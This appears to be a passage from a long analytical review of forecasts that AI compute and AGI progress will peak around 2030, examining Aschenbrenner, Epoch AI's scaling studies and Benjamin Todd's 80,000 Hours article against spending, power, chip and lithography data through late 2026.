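Kannegieter also pointed out that Aschenbrenner was raising money for an investment fund based on the same thesis. Readers have reason to be wary of a forecast whose author profits if others believe it, though the spending figures are easy to check. In *Situational Awareness*, by contrast, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson called the series one of the most extraordinary documents he had ever read. Aaronson had worked with Aschenbrenner at OpenAI and describes him as a friend.

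Most of these objections concern the 2027 forecast. The addendum's argument doesn't use the right-hand axis, and it would hold even if GPT-4 had very little intelligence, as long as some unknown number of further OOMs leads to AGI. The only criticism that applies to it is Marcus's list of unsolved problems, such as planning and reasoning, which more scale may not solve. Kannegieter also treats a ten-year delay as quite possible. A delay to 2037 would fall in the period when Aschenbrenner expects slower progress and thinks AGI is relatively unlikely to arrive in any single year.

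### Spending and borrowing by late 2026

Companies have spent faster than the table projected. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together expect capital spending of $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, according to both Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) and EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026). They spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. Roughly a quarter of all the capital spending in their histories took place in the first nine months of 2026.

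Some of that money pays for things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, but other companies are building too. Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, told the Dwarkesh Podcast that AI capital spending would come to a little over $1 trillion in 2026. That is twice the $500 billion in Aschenbrenner's table, and about a year ahead of his path. Dylan Patel expects around $2 trillion in 2027.

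More cautious forecasts now look too low. *The AI Power Surge*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, modelled three growth scenarios for generative AI, and the most aggressive put cumulative spending at $2.35 trillion by 2030. By Dylan Patel's figures, spending in 2026 and 2027 alone will exceed that.

Nvidia's accounts are consistent with this. Its quarterly revenue was $115.8 billion, double the figure of a year earlier, with about 93% from data centres, as Xinhua reported in *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (November 2026). That puts data-centre sales at about $430 billion a year, up from about $90 billion when Aschenbrenner wrote. To show that his projections weren't eccentric, he cited a forecast by Nvidia's rival AMD that the whole market for AI chips would reach $400 billion by 2027. Nvidia alone has passed that annual rate before 2027.

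Cluster sizes are harder to compare. Dylan Patel says OpenAI and Anthropic each began 2026 with about two gigawatts of computing capacity or a little less, and will each end it with more than five. These company totals include capacity for serving customers, while Aschenbrenner's one gigawatt for 2026 is for a single training cluster. Such a cluster would take less than a fifth of either company's year-end capacity, so each would have enough total capacity for one.

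The 100-gigawatt cluster of 2030 looks much further off. Dylan Patel expects the world to add about 30 gigawatts of AI capacity in 2026, 50 in 2027 and perhaps 70 in 2028. S&P Global (2026) forecasts that grid demand from data centres of every kind will reach about 183 gigawatts by 2030, a forecast it has raised from 117 gigawatts within a year. Even if all of that power served AI, it would be less than two fifths of US electricity production, whereas Aschenbrenner's table puts AI's share at 100%.

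Compute may come closer to Aschenbrenner's projections than power use does, because chips are becoming more efficient. His table uses about one kilowatt per H100-equivalent in every year, which leaves out any efficiency gains. Dylan Patel says the chips now going into data centres do three to five times as much work per watt as the previous generation. If that holds relative to the H100, the 100 million H100-equivalents that Aschenbrenner projected for the 2030 cluster would need 20 to 33 gigawatts, instead of about 100 gigawatts, or a fifth of the country's electricity.

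Revenue has kept closer to Aschenbrenner's forecast than a sceptic in 2024 would have guessed. Dylan Patel says Anthropic became profitable in the second quarter of 2026 and has earned as much as $50 million per megawatt of computing capacity that costs $10 million to $15 million. He expects the leading AI companies to take in hundreds of billions of dollars in 2027, but that is far less than the $2 trillion of investment he expects that year, so someone has to finance the difference.

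Much of the financing is debt. The largest cloud companies were on course to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026, and the Bank of England called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", according to Reuters in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (November 2026). The Bank warned that this makes trouble in one part of the system more likely to spread. It also thought share prices depended on AI delivering the expected profits. Some companies are also selling shares. *Hyperscalers Stack* (2026), from the newsletter Second Order by TKN, reports a $35 billion sale by Meta. Aschenbrenner had foreseen heavy corporate borrowing, but he saw it as a sign of confidence. The Bank worries that a disappointment could quickly cut off the money and so end the fast growth.

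Weak demand doesn't seem to be holding companies back for now. Fitzgerald notes that Microsoft cut its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion in October because other firms were late delivering capacity. Dylan Patel adds a constraint that is missing from Aschenbrenner's list of three one-time gains. OpenAI and Anthropic have held back their best models on safety grounds, which limits what they earn per megawatt and so what they can pay for more computing capacity.

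Because AI spending is ahead of Aschenbrenner's schedule, it would also reach his 2030 level sooner. He projected $8 trillion for that year, about a quarter of US GDP by his conversion. That is three doublings from the little over $1 trillion spent in 2026, and at the current pace spending would get there in 2029. The introduction to the Dwarkesh Podcast episode gives a total of more than $10 trillion in AI capital spending by the end of the decade. Aschenbrenner's projections, with estimates filled in for the odd years, add up to about $15.5 trillion from 2026 to 2030. If the total came to only a little over $10 trillion, and Dylan Patel's figures for 2026 and 2027 are right, spending would average about $2.3 trillion a year from 2028 to 2030, barely more than in 2027. In that case the one-time rise in spending would be nearly over by 2028, several years before the early 2030s.

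## Epoch AI, August 2024: can training runs keep growing through 2030?

Aschenbrenner projected what training clusters would look like if the trend continued. Two months later, in August 2024, Epoch AI published a study of whether it could. Training compute for the largest models was growing about fourfold a year. The researchers examined four possible limits on that growth: electric power, chip manufacturing, data, and latency (the delay in passing signals through ever larger training runs). They concluded that training runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP will likely be feasible by 2030.

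That is roughly 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4, which itself took about 10,000 times as much as GPT-2. It is also in line with the trend, since the largest runs of mid-2024 used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and six more years of fourfold annual growth would multiply that by about 4,000. The study adds an estimate of supply. For power, chips and data, the researchers estimated how much will be available in 2030 and how large a run it would support. For latency, they calculated how much computation fits into a run of limited length.

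| Constraint | Central estimate for 2030 | Largest feasible run in FLOP (80% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several sites | 8 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 100 million H100-equivalents, enough for 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

An H100-equivalent is as much computing power as one Nvidia H100 provides. The blank cells are cases where Epoch gives only a range.

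### Electric power

Epoch based its estimate of power demand on Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100s. Including cooling and other equipment, the cluster needed about 1,700 watts per chip, or 27 megawatts in total. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would use about 5,000 times as much compute. But Epoch expected chips to become four times more efficient by 2030, a switch to 8-bit numbers to double efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long, which spreads the work out. Together these changes cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 6 gigawatts. Aschenbrenner projected 100 gigawatts for a larger cluster.

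Supplying 6 gigawatts at one site would be difficult. Plans in 2024 ranged from Amazon's 960-megawatt contract with a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania to a 5-gigawatt campus that Microsoft and OpenAI were reportedly discussing. Even 5 gigawatts would be enough for the 2030 run only if training lasted more than 300 days.

Companies can get more power by spreading a training run over several regions. Epoch estimated that US data centres had a capacity of about 40 gigawatts and that 15% yearly growth would take this to 90 gigawatts by 2030. Other uses, such as ordinary cloud computing, would need about 60, leaving 30 for AI. The best-placed company might have a third of that and put 80% of its share into one training run, which gives the central estimate of 8 gigawatts. Distance between the data centres matters little, because even the delay on an 11,000-kilometre loop of fibre would allow runs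 of about 6 × 10³¹ FLOP.

In this calculation, AI gets whatever other users leave over, so the result is very sensitive to the growth rate. About 12 gigawatts would remain for AI with 10% growth instead of 15%, and about 60 with 20% growth. Epoch considered anything from 10% to 30% achievable.

The most important assumption, which Epoch calls conservative, is that power supply grows no faster than utilities and independent analysts forecast. Money would not be the obstacle, since the power infrastructure for a run in 2030 would cost only about 40% as much as the chips. Gas and solar plants take less than two years to build, and the United States added a net 250 gigawatts of gas capacity between 2000 and 2010. But new transmission lines take about ten years, and new power plants had recently waited about five years for a grid connection.

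### Chips

The bottlenecks in AI chip production in 2024 were high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins the memory to the processor. Silicon was not scarce, since the two million H100s that Nvidia was expected to ship that year needed only about 5% of TSMC's capacity for that class of chip. Epoch expected production of AI chips to grow by 30% to 100% a year, in line with growth in memory and packaging.

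That range is the most important assumption here, because over six years yearly production would grow about fivefold at 30% a year and 64-fold at 100%. Epoch also assumed that each year's chips would be 44% faster than the last, and that one company would own between 10% and 40% of the world's stock and use about 80% of its chips for training. The central result, 100 million H100-equivalents for one run, is several times the 20 million or so that the trend requires.

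If TSMC devoted all of its most advanced capacity to AI chips, the limit would rise to between 10³⁰ and 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. This estimate accounts for the lithography machines that print chips only indirectly, through forecasts of TSMC's output. Those machines matter more in 80,000 Hours' version of the argument.

### Data

Two rules of thumb connect data to compute. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, and the "Chinchilla" rule says that a model makes best use of its compute with about 20 tokens per parameter. With $N$ parameters and $D$ tokens, compute is

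$$C = 6ND = 6 \times \frac{D}{20} \times D = 0.3D^2.$$

Epoch estimated that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens of unique text, over 30 times the largest known training set of the time. By the formula, this is enough for a run of about 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP, while a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need about 800 trillion tokens. If the fourfold trend continued, developers would use up the web's text in about five years, just before the end of the decade.

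Images and video could fill the gap. If each image or second of video is worth 22 tokens of text, as Epoch assumed, they would roughly triple the supply of data. This would allow training runs about ten times larger, because compute rises with the square of the data. But the researchers call the exchange rate "an extremely rough guess" and consider anything from 2 to 290 tokens possible. They also question how much visual data helps a model reason. Because of these uncertainties, the range for data is the widest of the four.

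The Chinchilla rule may also underestimate how much data a run needs. *Slowdown After 2028*, a later essay, considers sparse models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, and assumes 240 tokens per parameter instead of 20. A 2026 run of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP would then need 400 trillion tokens. By the same arithmetic, Epoch's 2030 run would need about 2.8 quadrillion, more than three times as many as under the Chinchilla rule. Developers can stretch the supply by repeating text, since training on the same text five times is not much worse than training on five times as much fresh text.

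Epoch left synthetic data (training material that AI models generate) out of its estimate because the evidence was mixed. If synthetic data works, the supply of data may stop being a limit, but a run would need roughly twice the compute.

### Latency

During training, a model processes data in batches. The signal for each batch has to pass forward and backward through every layer in order, and the next batch can't start until the model has updated its parameters. Adding chips doesn't remove this wait. The shortest possible training time is therefore

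$$T = t \times L \times \frac{D}{B},$$

where $t$ is the minimum delay per layer, $L$ is the number of layers, and $D/B$ is the number of batches. Larger models have more layers and need more data, so the minimum time rises until it exceeds the longest run that a company will tolerate. Epoch set this at nine months.

The estimate depends crucially on how large a batch can usefully be. Larger batches let a model train in fewer steps, but beyond a certain size they bring little benefit. Epoch started from 60 million tokens, reputedly GPT-4's batch size, and guessed that the useful size grows with the cube root of the number of parameters. Even the low end of the resulting range is 15 times the size of the 2030 run. If training runs kept growing fourfold a year, developers would reach it around 2032.

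### What binds first, and why 2030

In Epoch's analysis, power is the first constraint on the growth of training runs, and chip production is the second. But power may be easier to expand than chip production, because the energy industry is less concentrated and a company that plans three to five years ahead can have new power plants built.

The ranges for power, chips and data all extend below 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, so training compute could fall short of the trend, but the shortfall might be mild. If power allowed only 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, the bottom of the range for training spread across several sites, compute would still grow about 2.7-fold a year from 2024 to 2030.

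Epoch's researchers say that AI could advance as much by the end of the decade as it did from GPT-2 to GPT-4, but they give no date for AGI. They also don't claim that companies will pay for such training runs, which would need clusters costing hundreds of billions of dollars. People at Epoch held widely differing views on AGI itself, and Ege Erdil argued for much later dates in Epoch's *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*.

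The study also doesn't say that growth ends in 2030, which is just the last year it covers. This is easier to miss in later reports. Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?*, from September 2025, says "Scaling is likely to continue until 2030", and the International AI Safety Report 2026 uses similar wording. "Until 2030" can mean "at least until 2030" or "until 2030 and no longer". The 2024 study supports only the first meaning, but the "this decade or bust" argument depends on something close to the second.

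Even so, Epoch's numbers imply a slowdown soon after 2030. In its central case, one company can gather 8 gigawatts in 2030, and the trend requires 6. Power capacity for AI grows by 47% a year in that case and chips become 28% more efficient each year, so the available power supports about 1.9 times as much compute each year. If those rates continued after 2030, training compute that grew fourfold a year would use up the margin in about five months. It would reach the chip limit two to five years after 2030. But this calculation cautiously assumes that nobody builds extra power plants for AI.

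### The September 2025 study

Google DeepMind commissioned Epoch's second study, *AI in 2030*, but the views in it are its authors' own. *AI in 2030* again found that growth could continue to 2030, this time with training runs of about 10²⁹ FLOP, half the earlier figure. Such a run would have taken the largest AI cluster of 2020 over 3,000 years. The study estimated that the cluster needed for it in 2030 would cost about $200 billion.

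The new run is smaller but needs more power, about 10 gigawatts instead of 6. This is probably mainly because Epoch no longer expected training runs to become much longer. A company that starts training later can use better chips and algorithms, so a very long run risks being out of date when it finishes. Without the threefold lengthening, the 2024 method gives about 9 gigawatts for a run of 10²⁹ FLOP.

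Epoch now considered investment the largest uncertainty. Companies' plans were consistent with the trend until 2028. After that, continuing the trend depended on AI revenue, which had been roughly tripling each year and would have to reach hundreds of billions of dollars. Data looked less worrying than in 2024. Public human-written text might run out around 2027, but the new reasoning models could learn from text that models generate while solving problems with checkable answers. For its R1 model, the Chinese company DeepSeek had turned human data estimated at tens of millions of tokens into trillions of tokens for training.

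The 2024 estimates assumed that a company could put 80% of its compute into a training run, but the 2025 study reports that 60% to 80% had been going to inference, or running finished models. If training gets only the remaining 20% to 40%, the central power estimate falls from 8 gigawatts to between 2 and 4. Companies can raise training's share by moving compute from inference for a few months, but they would have to turn paying customers away.

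The study also gives a better sense of when the total supply of computing capacity might limit the growth of training runs. The largest runs were using about 2.5% of the world's AI computing capacity while they lasted. Epoch expected total capacity to grow 2.3-fold a year and training compute four- to fivefold. At those rates, the largest run would need a quarter of world capacity between late 2028 and the end of 2029. Epoch had thought that was about the most one run could get. If total capacity grew threefold a year and training compute fivefold, the largest run would reach that share in 2030. This is a firmer basis for expecting a slowdown around 2030 than anything in the 2024 study, although Epoch doesn't draw that conclusion.

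#### Forecast abilities

Epoch forecast AI's abilities by extending trends on existing benchmarks. It expected AI to solve SWE-bench, a set of well-defined software problems, in 2026, and FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions, perhaps as early as 2027. By 2030, it expected AI to write complex scientific software from a plain-language description, help mathematicians turn sketches into formal proofs, and answer open-ended questions about laboratory procedures. Epoch also expected AI assistants to make desk-based research at least 10% to 20% more productive.

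They meant these forecasts as a minimum, and AI has gone well beyond them in mathematics. The study listed proving a substantial new theorem without human help among the tasks where more compute had not yet brought much improvement. It was unclear when AI would manage this, though it might be before 2030. On an Epoch AI podcast in 2025, Yafah Edelman, the organisation's head of data and trends, said she wouldn't be that surprised if AI solved the Riemann hypothesis within five years. In November 2026, a mathematician at Anthropic released a proof found with the company's AI (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, November 2026). The mathematician had guided the approach, so the AI did not work alone.

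More training compute can't be the whole explanation. Epoch AI's combined index of benchmark results has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Growth in training compute did not accelerate to match. Even with a roughly correct forecast of compute, then, a forecast of what it will achieve can be off by years.

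Epoch says its method can't predict when AGI will arrive. AGI may need new algorithms as well as more compute, and some abilities showed no improvement with scale, so Epoch had no trend to extrapolate for them.

### Longer lead times

The same month, Edelman and her colleague Anson Ho argued in *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* that the slowdown would come soon. The article appeared in Gradient Updates, an Epoch AI newsletter for individual authors' commentary that doesn't necessarily represent the view of Epoch AI as a whole.

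Edelman and Ho start from the behaviour of investors. Nobody will pay for a thousandfold increase in compute at once, because the cost is enormous and the return uncertain. Investors will instead pay for perhaps a tenfold increase, wait to see how much the resulting products earn, and then decide about the next one. The wait gets longer as the projects get bigger:

| Investment in compute | What the company has to do | Lead time |
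|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rent chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buy chips | About half a year |
| $3 billion | Build a data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | Build a very large data centre or a power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | Upgrade a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Build a new chip factory | 4–5 years |

Their best guess is that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to lead times. OpenAI probably had more than $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, and the value was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that pace, it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Longer lead times would delay this to about 2035, which implies average growth of only about 1.5-fold a year.

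In this slowdown, unlike the one Aschenbrenner describes, growth weakens gradually from the mid-2020s, with no particular break around 2030. The yearly chance of AGI would fall earlier and more slowly, and more of the total probability would lie in the 2030s.

The model is rough. Edelman and Ho use a figure of one year per tenfold increase for most of the article, but near the end they imply eight months and concede that four is plausible. Companies can also build unusually fast, as xAI did when it finished the first phase of its Colossus data centre in 122 days instead of the normal one or two years. And the model applies to all the compute a company has, not directly to its largest training run, so companies could keep training compute growing fivefold a year for another year or two by giving training a larger share.

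Edelman also expected training compute to grow more slowly because runs could not keep getting longer at the same rate. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months between 2019 and 2025, which is growth of about 2.5-fold a year. Training compute grew faster than this partly because runs were lengthening by about 1.4-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, runs would reach about nine months around 2027, and there are economic reasons not to train for longer. On the podcast, Edelman expected growth in training compute to fall from fivefold a year towards 2.5- or threefold within about two years.

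She still expected a training run of 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030. The two predictions are consistent because xAI had already used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4 in 2025, and growth of a little under threefold a year from there is enough to reach 10²⁹ by the end of 2030. Epoch's forecast could therefore come true even if the fourfold trend ends before then.

### Has the trend held?

The growth in training compute that Epoch AI's 2024 study assumed held until 2025. Since then, companies have published too little about their training runs for anyone to be sure it has continued. Epoch estimates that training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020 (90% interval: four to six), slightly faster than the study assumed. But most of the evidence is from before 2026, and Epoch notes that it has had limited data on closed models since early 2025.

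Grok 4 was well ahead of the fourfold annual trend when it appeared, but in September 2026 it was still the largest training run that Epoch knew of. Fourfold annual growth from 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in August 2024 would have reached about 9 × 10²⁶ by then, nearly twice Grok 4's compute. Either growth has slowed or companies have trained larger models without disclosing it.

They certainly had enough chips. With Epoch's usual assumptions about chip speed and efficiency, 130,000 H100-equivalents could complete a run of 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days. OpenAI had about 1.7 million at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, had about 1.5 million in November 2026. Its owner, SpaceXAI, could use all of them for 100 days to train a model with about 10²⁸ FLOP, which the fourfold trend would not reach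 until mid-2028.

The lead-time model predicted that companies' total compute would grow more slowly, which hasn't happened so far. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the growth of compute spending in November 2026 at fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. Both are well above the 2.2-fold rate from which Edelman and Ho expected growth to slow. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter. A gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, close to Edelman and Ho's estimate, so companies seem to be committing to the next project without waiting for results from the last. The model could still prove right at larger scales, where companies need new chip factories.

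The 2024 study's power estimate also looks too cautious. In its central case, the best-placed company would have about 10 gigawatts of AI capacity in 2030, but OpenAI expected to reach the low double digits of gigawatts in 2027.

Total computing capacity is growing more slowly than the leading companies' own capacity. The installed total roughly tripled in 2025. Newly sold computing power is growing 2.5-fold a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some sign of a further slowdown, but it isn't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

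Epoch estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, so their compute can grow faster than the industry's for only a few years. If they start at 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world's total triples, they will have about 80% within five years. After that, fourfold growth would require the whole industry's spending to more than double every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch thinks this is feasible only if AI begins to speed up economic growth dramatically. Even if spending stopped growing, companies would keep adding chips for years and the chips would keep improving, so Epoch doesn't expect progress to hit a "wall" in 2029.

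## 80,000 Hours, March 2025 and October 2026: the case for AGI by 2030 and its revision

Benjamin Todd's article *Will we have AGI by 2030?* is the fullest statement of the "this decade or bust" argument. Aschenbrenner covered the argument only in a short addendum, and Epoch AI studied the growth of compute without predicting when AGI will arrive. Todd forecasts compute and what AI will be able to do with it, explains what could stop the growth, and gives odds. He published the article in March 2025 and revised it heavily in October 2026.

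Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice and urges readers to work on reducing the risks from AI. The article introduces the organization's guide to such careers. When a reader asked in 2025 what the article was for, Todd answered that, in his experience, people are most likely to take AI risk seriously once they believe powerful AI might come soon. So he has a motive to persuade people that AGI will come soon, though he also lists many ways he could be wrong and links to his critics.

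### The March 2025 version

Todd attributed recent progress to four drivers. Developers were pretraining larger models, mostly by having them predict text. They were using reinforcement learning to teach models to reason, by setting problems with checkable answers and reinforcing the chains of reasoning that led to correct ones. They were letting models reason for longer about each problem. They were also building agents, which combine a model with memory and tools to work through tasks with many steps.

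All four drivers had room to grow. DeepSeek had spent only about $1 million on compute for the reinforcement learning of its R1 model, and the largest companies could afford a thousand times as much. By around 2028, a company could train a model with 300,000 times more effective compute than GPT-4, as big a step as from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Todd expected the drivers to continue until 2028 and perhaps 2032. He extended the benchmark trends to 2028 and projected AI that would have expert knowledge of every field and could finish projects of several weeks on its own.

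He then listed the obstacles to further growth. A training run of the size he expected in 2028 would cost about $10 billion, which Google or Microsoft could pay out of a year's profits. The next tenfold increase would take hundreds of billions of dollars, and the one after that trillions. Nobody would spend trillions unless AI became a top military priority or already earned trillions, and AI that earned so much would probably be AGI. AI chips were on course to use at least 4% of US electricity by 2028, so ten times as many would need 40%. TSMC could comfortably make five times as many AI chips as it did then, but 50 times would be a huge challenge. Latency, which Epoch AI had also studied, might rule out training runs a generation beyond those of 2028. Companies would also run short of researchers.

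One reader thought Todd had badly underestimated the cost, and estimated that the computing system for a "GPT-6" in 2028 would cost about $360 billion. They disagreed mostly because they defined a generation differently. The reader counted 100 times more raw compute per generation, which puts GPT-6 at 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Todd counted 500 times more effective compute, part of which comes from better algorithms, so his version needed only about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP and a cluster costing about $60 billion. By Todd's count, a single run would cost $130 billion in 2031 and a couple of trillion dollars in 2034. The reader also doubted that most algorithmic gains keep multiplying over such large increases in scale, and if they don't, money runs out sooner than Todd thought.

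Todd described the result as a race in which AI has to earn enough to pay for its next round of training before that round becomes unaffordable, and start contributing to research before companies run out of people to hire. He expected the "moment of truth" between 2028 and 2032. In one scenario, AI has transformative effects by about 2030 and progress continues or speeds up. In the other, progress slows, AI remains a tool, and the world looks more or less normal. He put the odds at roughly 50:50, but said his estimate could range from 30% to 80% depending on the day.

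### Fourteen years or seven?

In the 2025 version, Todd used the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 to show how much a slowdown would matter. That step takes 2.5 years when compute and algorithmic efficiency grow threefold a year. He wrote that an advance of the same size would take more than 14 years if they grew only 50% a year, but the correct figure is about half that.

If compute and algorithms each triple every year, effective compute grows ninefold a year, and in 2.5 years it grows by a factor of 9^2.5, or 243. The time needed to repeat that advance depends on what the 50% refers to. If effective compute as a whole grows by 50% a year, the first calculation below applies. If compute and algorithms each grow by 50%, effective compute grows by 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 times a year, and the second applies:

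$$\frac{\ln 243}{\ln 1.5} \approx 13.5 \text{ years}, \qquad \frac{\ln 243}{\ln 2.25} \approx 6.8 \text{ years}.$$

If the advance is 300-fold instead of 243-fold, the results are 14.1 and 7.0 years, so Todd probably got "over 14" this way. But his sentence compares 50% growth with threefold growth, and the result is 14 years only if threefold describes each factor separately and 50% describes the two together. If both figures describe each factor separately, or both describe the two together, the result is just under seven years.

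The difference affects how bad the "bust" would be. If fast growth ends in 2030, a 14-year wait allows one more advance of that size by 2044, and a seven-year wait allows two.

The October 2026 text gives more modest figures. Todd now expects two years' worth of progress to take three to five years if growth in compute slows, and five to seven if growth in the research workforce also slows dramatically. These figures fit the second calculation. At 80,000 Hours' rates, compute grows fourfold a year and algorithms improve threefold, so effective compute grows 144-fold in two years. The same gain would take 3.3 years if only compute growth slowed to 50% a year, and 6.1 years if both rates slowed to 50%. A step like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would then take roughly six to nine years.

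### New odds in October 2026

| | March 2025 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of AGI | Matches people at most knowledge work | Does almost all cognitive tasks better than people |
| Scenarios | Transformative AI by about 2030: 50%. Slower progress: 50% | Fast: 40%. Medium, before 2036: 30%. Others, including long: 30% |
| How far the odds vary from day to day | From 30% to 80% | By 25 percentage points |
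| Yearly revenue of frontier AI | Over $10 billion | About $100 billion |
| Main obstacle to more compute | Money | Chip production |
| Decisive period | 2028–2032 | 2028–2032 |

In the fast scenario, AI has transformative effects within the next few years. In the medium scenario, that hasn't happened by 2029 and progress starts to slow, but AI is close enough by then that it still automates coding in the early 2030s. In the long scenario, AI never gets good at ill-defined work that takes months or years, and life stays fairly normal for decades. The odds apply only if neither governments nor companies impose a major pause. 80,000 Hours also puts the chance of AGI by 2035 at more than 50%.

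AI improved faster than Todd expected. In August 2025 he forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but models had mastered the benchmark by September 2026. Yet he didn't raise his odds of AGI this decade. He seems mainly to have moved probability from "much later" to the early 2030s, though the two sets of scenarios don't match exactly and his estimates vary from day to day by more than the change.

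That shift makes the argument milder. If the fast scenario covers October 2026 to the end of 2029, it has about 12 percentage points of probability a year. The medium scenario has five points a year from 2030 to 2035, so the yearly probability falls by more than half, consistent with the argument. But someone who reaches January 2030 without transformative AI has to rescale the odds. Half of the remaining 60% lies in the next six years, a chance of about 11% a year, compared with about 15% a year before 2030. Todd writes that the annual probability "decreases substantially" if AI that can contribute to AI research doesn't arrive before 2028–2032, but by his own odds, someone still waiting in 2030 should lower it by only about a quarter.

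### The dispute over expert surveys

Both versions open with predictions of early AGI from the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In an online discussion of the 2025 version, several readers objected that these executives profit from the prediction. One reader cited surveys with much later dates. The median AI expert in one survey gave even odds that AI would automate all human jobs by 2116, and the median superforecaster in another gave even odds of AGI by 2081.

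Todd replied that the superforecasters had answered in 2022, before ChatGPT. He said they had also made very inaccurate forecasts about compute, didn't seem to know much about AI, and had earned their reputation on near-term political questions. The AI experts had given a 25% chance in the same survey that AI could do all tasks better than a human by 2032. Todd couldn't see why automating all jobs should take so much longer, and suspected that the experts hadn't thought about it carefully. He added that in 2023 they had expected AI to need until 2025 to write simple Python programs, which it could probably do already.

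Another reader then asked why Todd had quoted the chief executives at all if he thought so little of expert opinion, since he seemed to count experts only when they agreed with him. This is a fair criticism of how the article is written, and the revision still has the same opening. The criticism does less damage to the argument, because Todd's case for a decisive period around 2030 rests on trends in compute and staff. The survey answers are weak evidence in either direction, because a small change in a question's wording moves the date by decades. Todd concludes only that AGI by 2030 falls within the range of expert opinion.

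### Why money matters less than it did

AI companies now earn far more than they did in March 2025. 80,000 Hours reports that frontier AI revenue grew threefold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and 5.5-fold so far in 2026, and is now about $100 billion a year. A $10 billion training run would cost a tenth of that. If revenue keeps growing three- to 5.5-fold a year, it would reach $1 trillion in one to two years, and companies could then afford to invest hundreds of billions.

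In 2025 Todd treated trillions of dollars of revenue as a sign that AGI had probably arrived. He now thinks AI could earn trillions within one to three years. Threefold growth would take revenue to around $10 trillion in about 2030, and he guesses that an AI earning that much could do most remote work. $10 trillion is a little under a tenth of world output, while white-collar wages are about a quarter of it.

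The first few steps of this projection are more convincing than the last. Revenue grows this fast only while AI keeps improving, as Todd acknowledges, so a forecast of $10 trillion assumes most of the progress it is supposed to demonstrate. But scepticism based on revenue has done badly so far. In 2025, one reader doubted AGI by 2027 because OpenAI reportedly expected only $100 billion to $120 billion of revenue in 2029, but the frontier companies together reached that scale in 2026.

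### Lithography

While money became easier to find, two other sources of fast growth were running out. In 2024, reinforcement learning used only a tiny fraction of training compute, so companies could expand it much faster than the total. Reinforcement learning now uses most of that compute, so it can grow only as fast as the total does. AI chips have likewise gone from a minor product for TSMC to about half of its most advanced capacity. If that share doubles again, AI chips will take up all of that capacity, and further growth will depend on new factories.

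New chip factories need lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon with light. The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which the most advanced chips require. Todd writes that even at full capacity, ASML might supply only enough machines for world chip production to grow by 20% a year from 2029. If chips also became 30% more efficient each year, compute would grow by roughly 50% a year (1.2 × 1.3), compared with recent growth of three- to fivefold a year.

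Todd took this limit from Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, who explained it on the Dwarkesh Podcast in March 2026. A gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips requires about 55,000 wafers (silicon discs) of the most advanced type, and each goes through an EUV machine about 20 times. That makes 1.1 million passes, and memory and other chips bring the total to about two million. One machine handles 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, which comes to nearly 600,000 passes a year. Making a gigawatt of chips a year therefore takes about three and a half machines.

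ASML was making about 70 machines a year and expected to make 80 in 2027 and a little over 100 by 2030. Chipmakers already had 250 to 300, so they would have about 700 by the end of the decade. If output rose steadily, the number of machines in use would grow by about 18% in 2029 and 17% in 2030, a little below Todd's 20%. Newer machines also work faster. Dylan Patel left this out for simplicity, but it could make up the difference. If ASML then stayed at 100 a year, growth would fall to about 14% in 2031 and keep falling.

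Growth in compute probably won't slow to 50% as early as 2029, however. In a later Dwarkesh Podcast interview, Dylan Patel agreed that the world would have over 200 gigawatts of AI capacity by the end of 2028, and he expected it to add 90 to 100 more in 2029. That would increase gigawatts by nearly half, and compute would grow faster because the new chips will do more work per watt than the old ones. AI could also take more machines away from phones and laptops. The 70 gigawatts he expects in 2028 would occupy only about half of the machines in use by then, though he thinks the phone and laptop industries have little capacity left to give up.

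#### Could AI companies pay for more machines?

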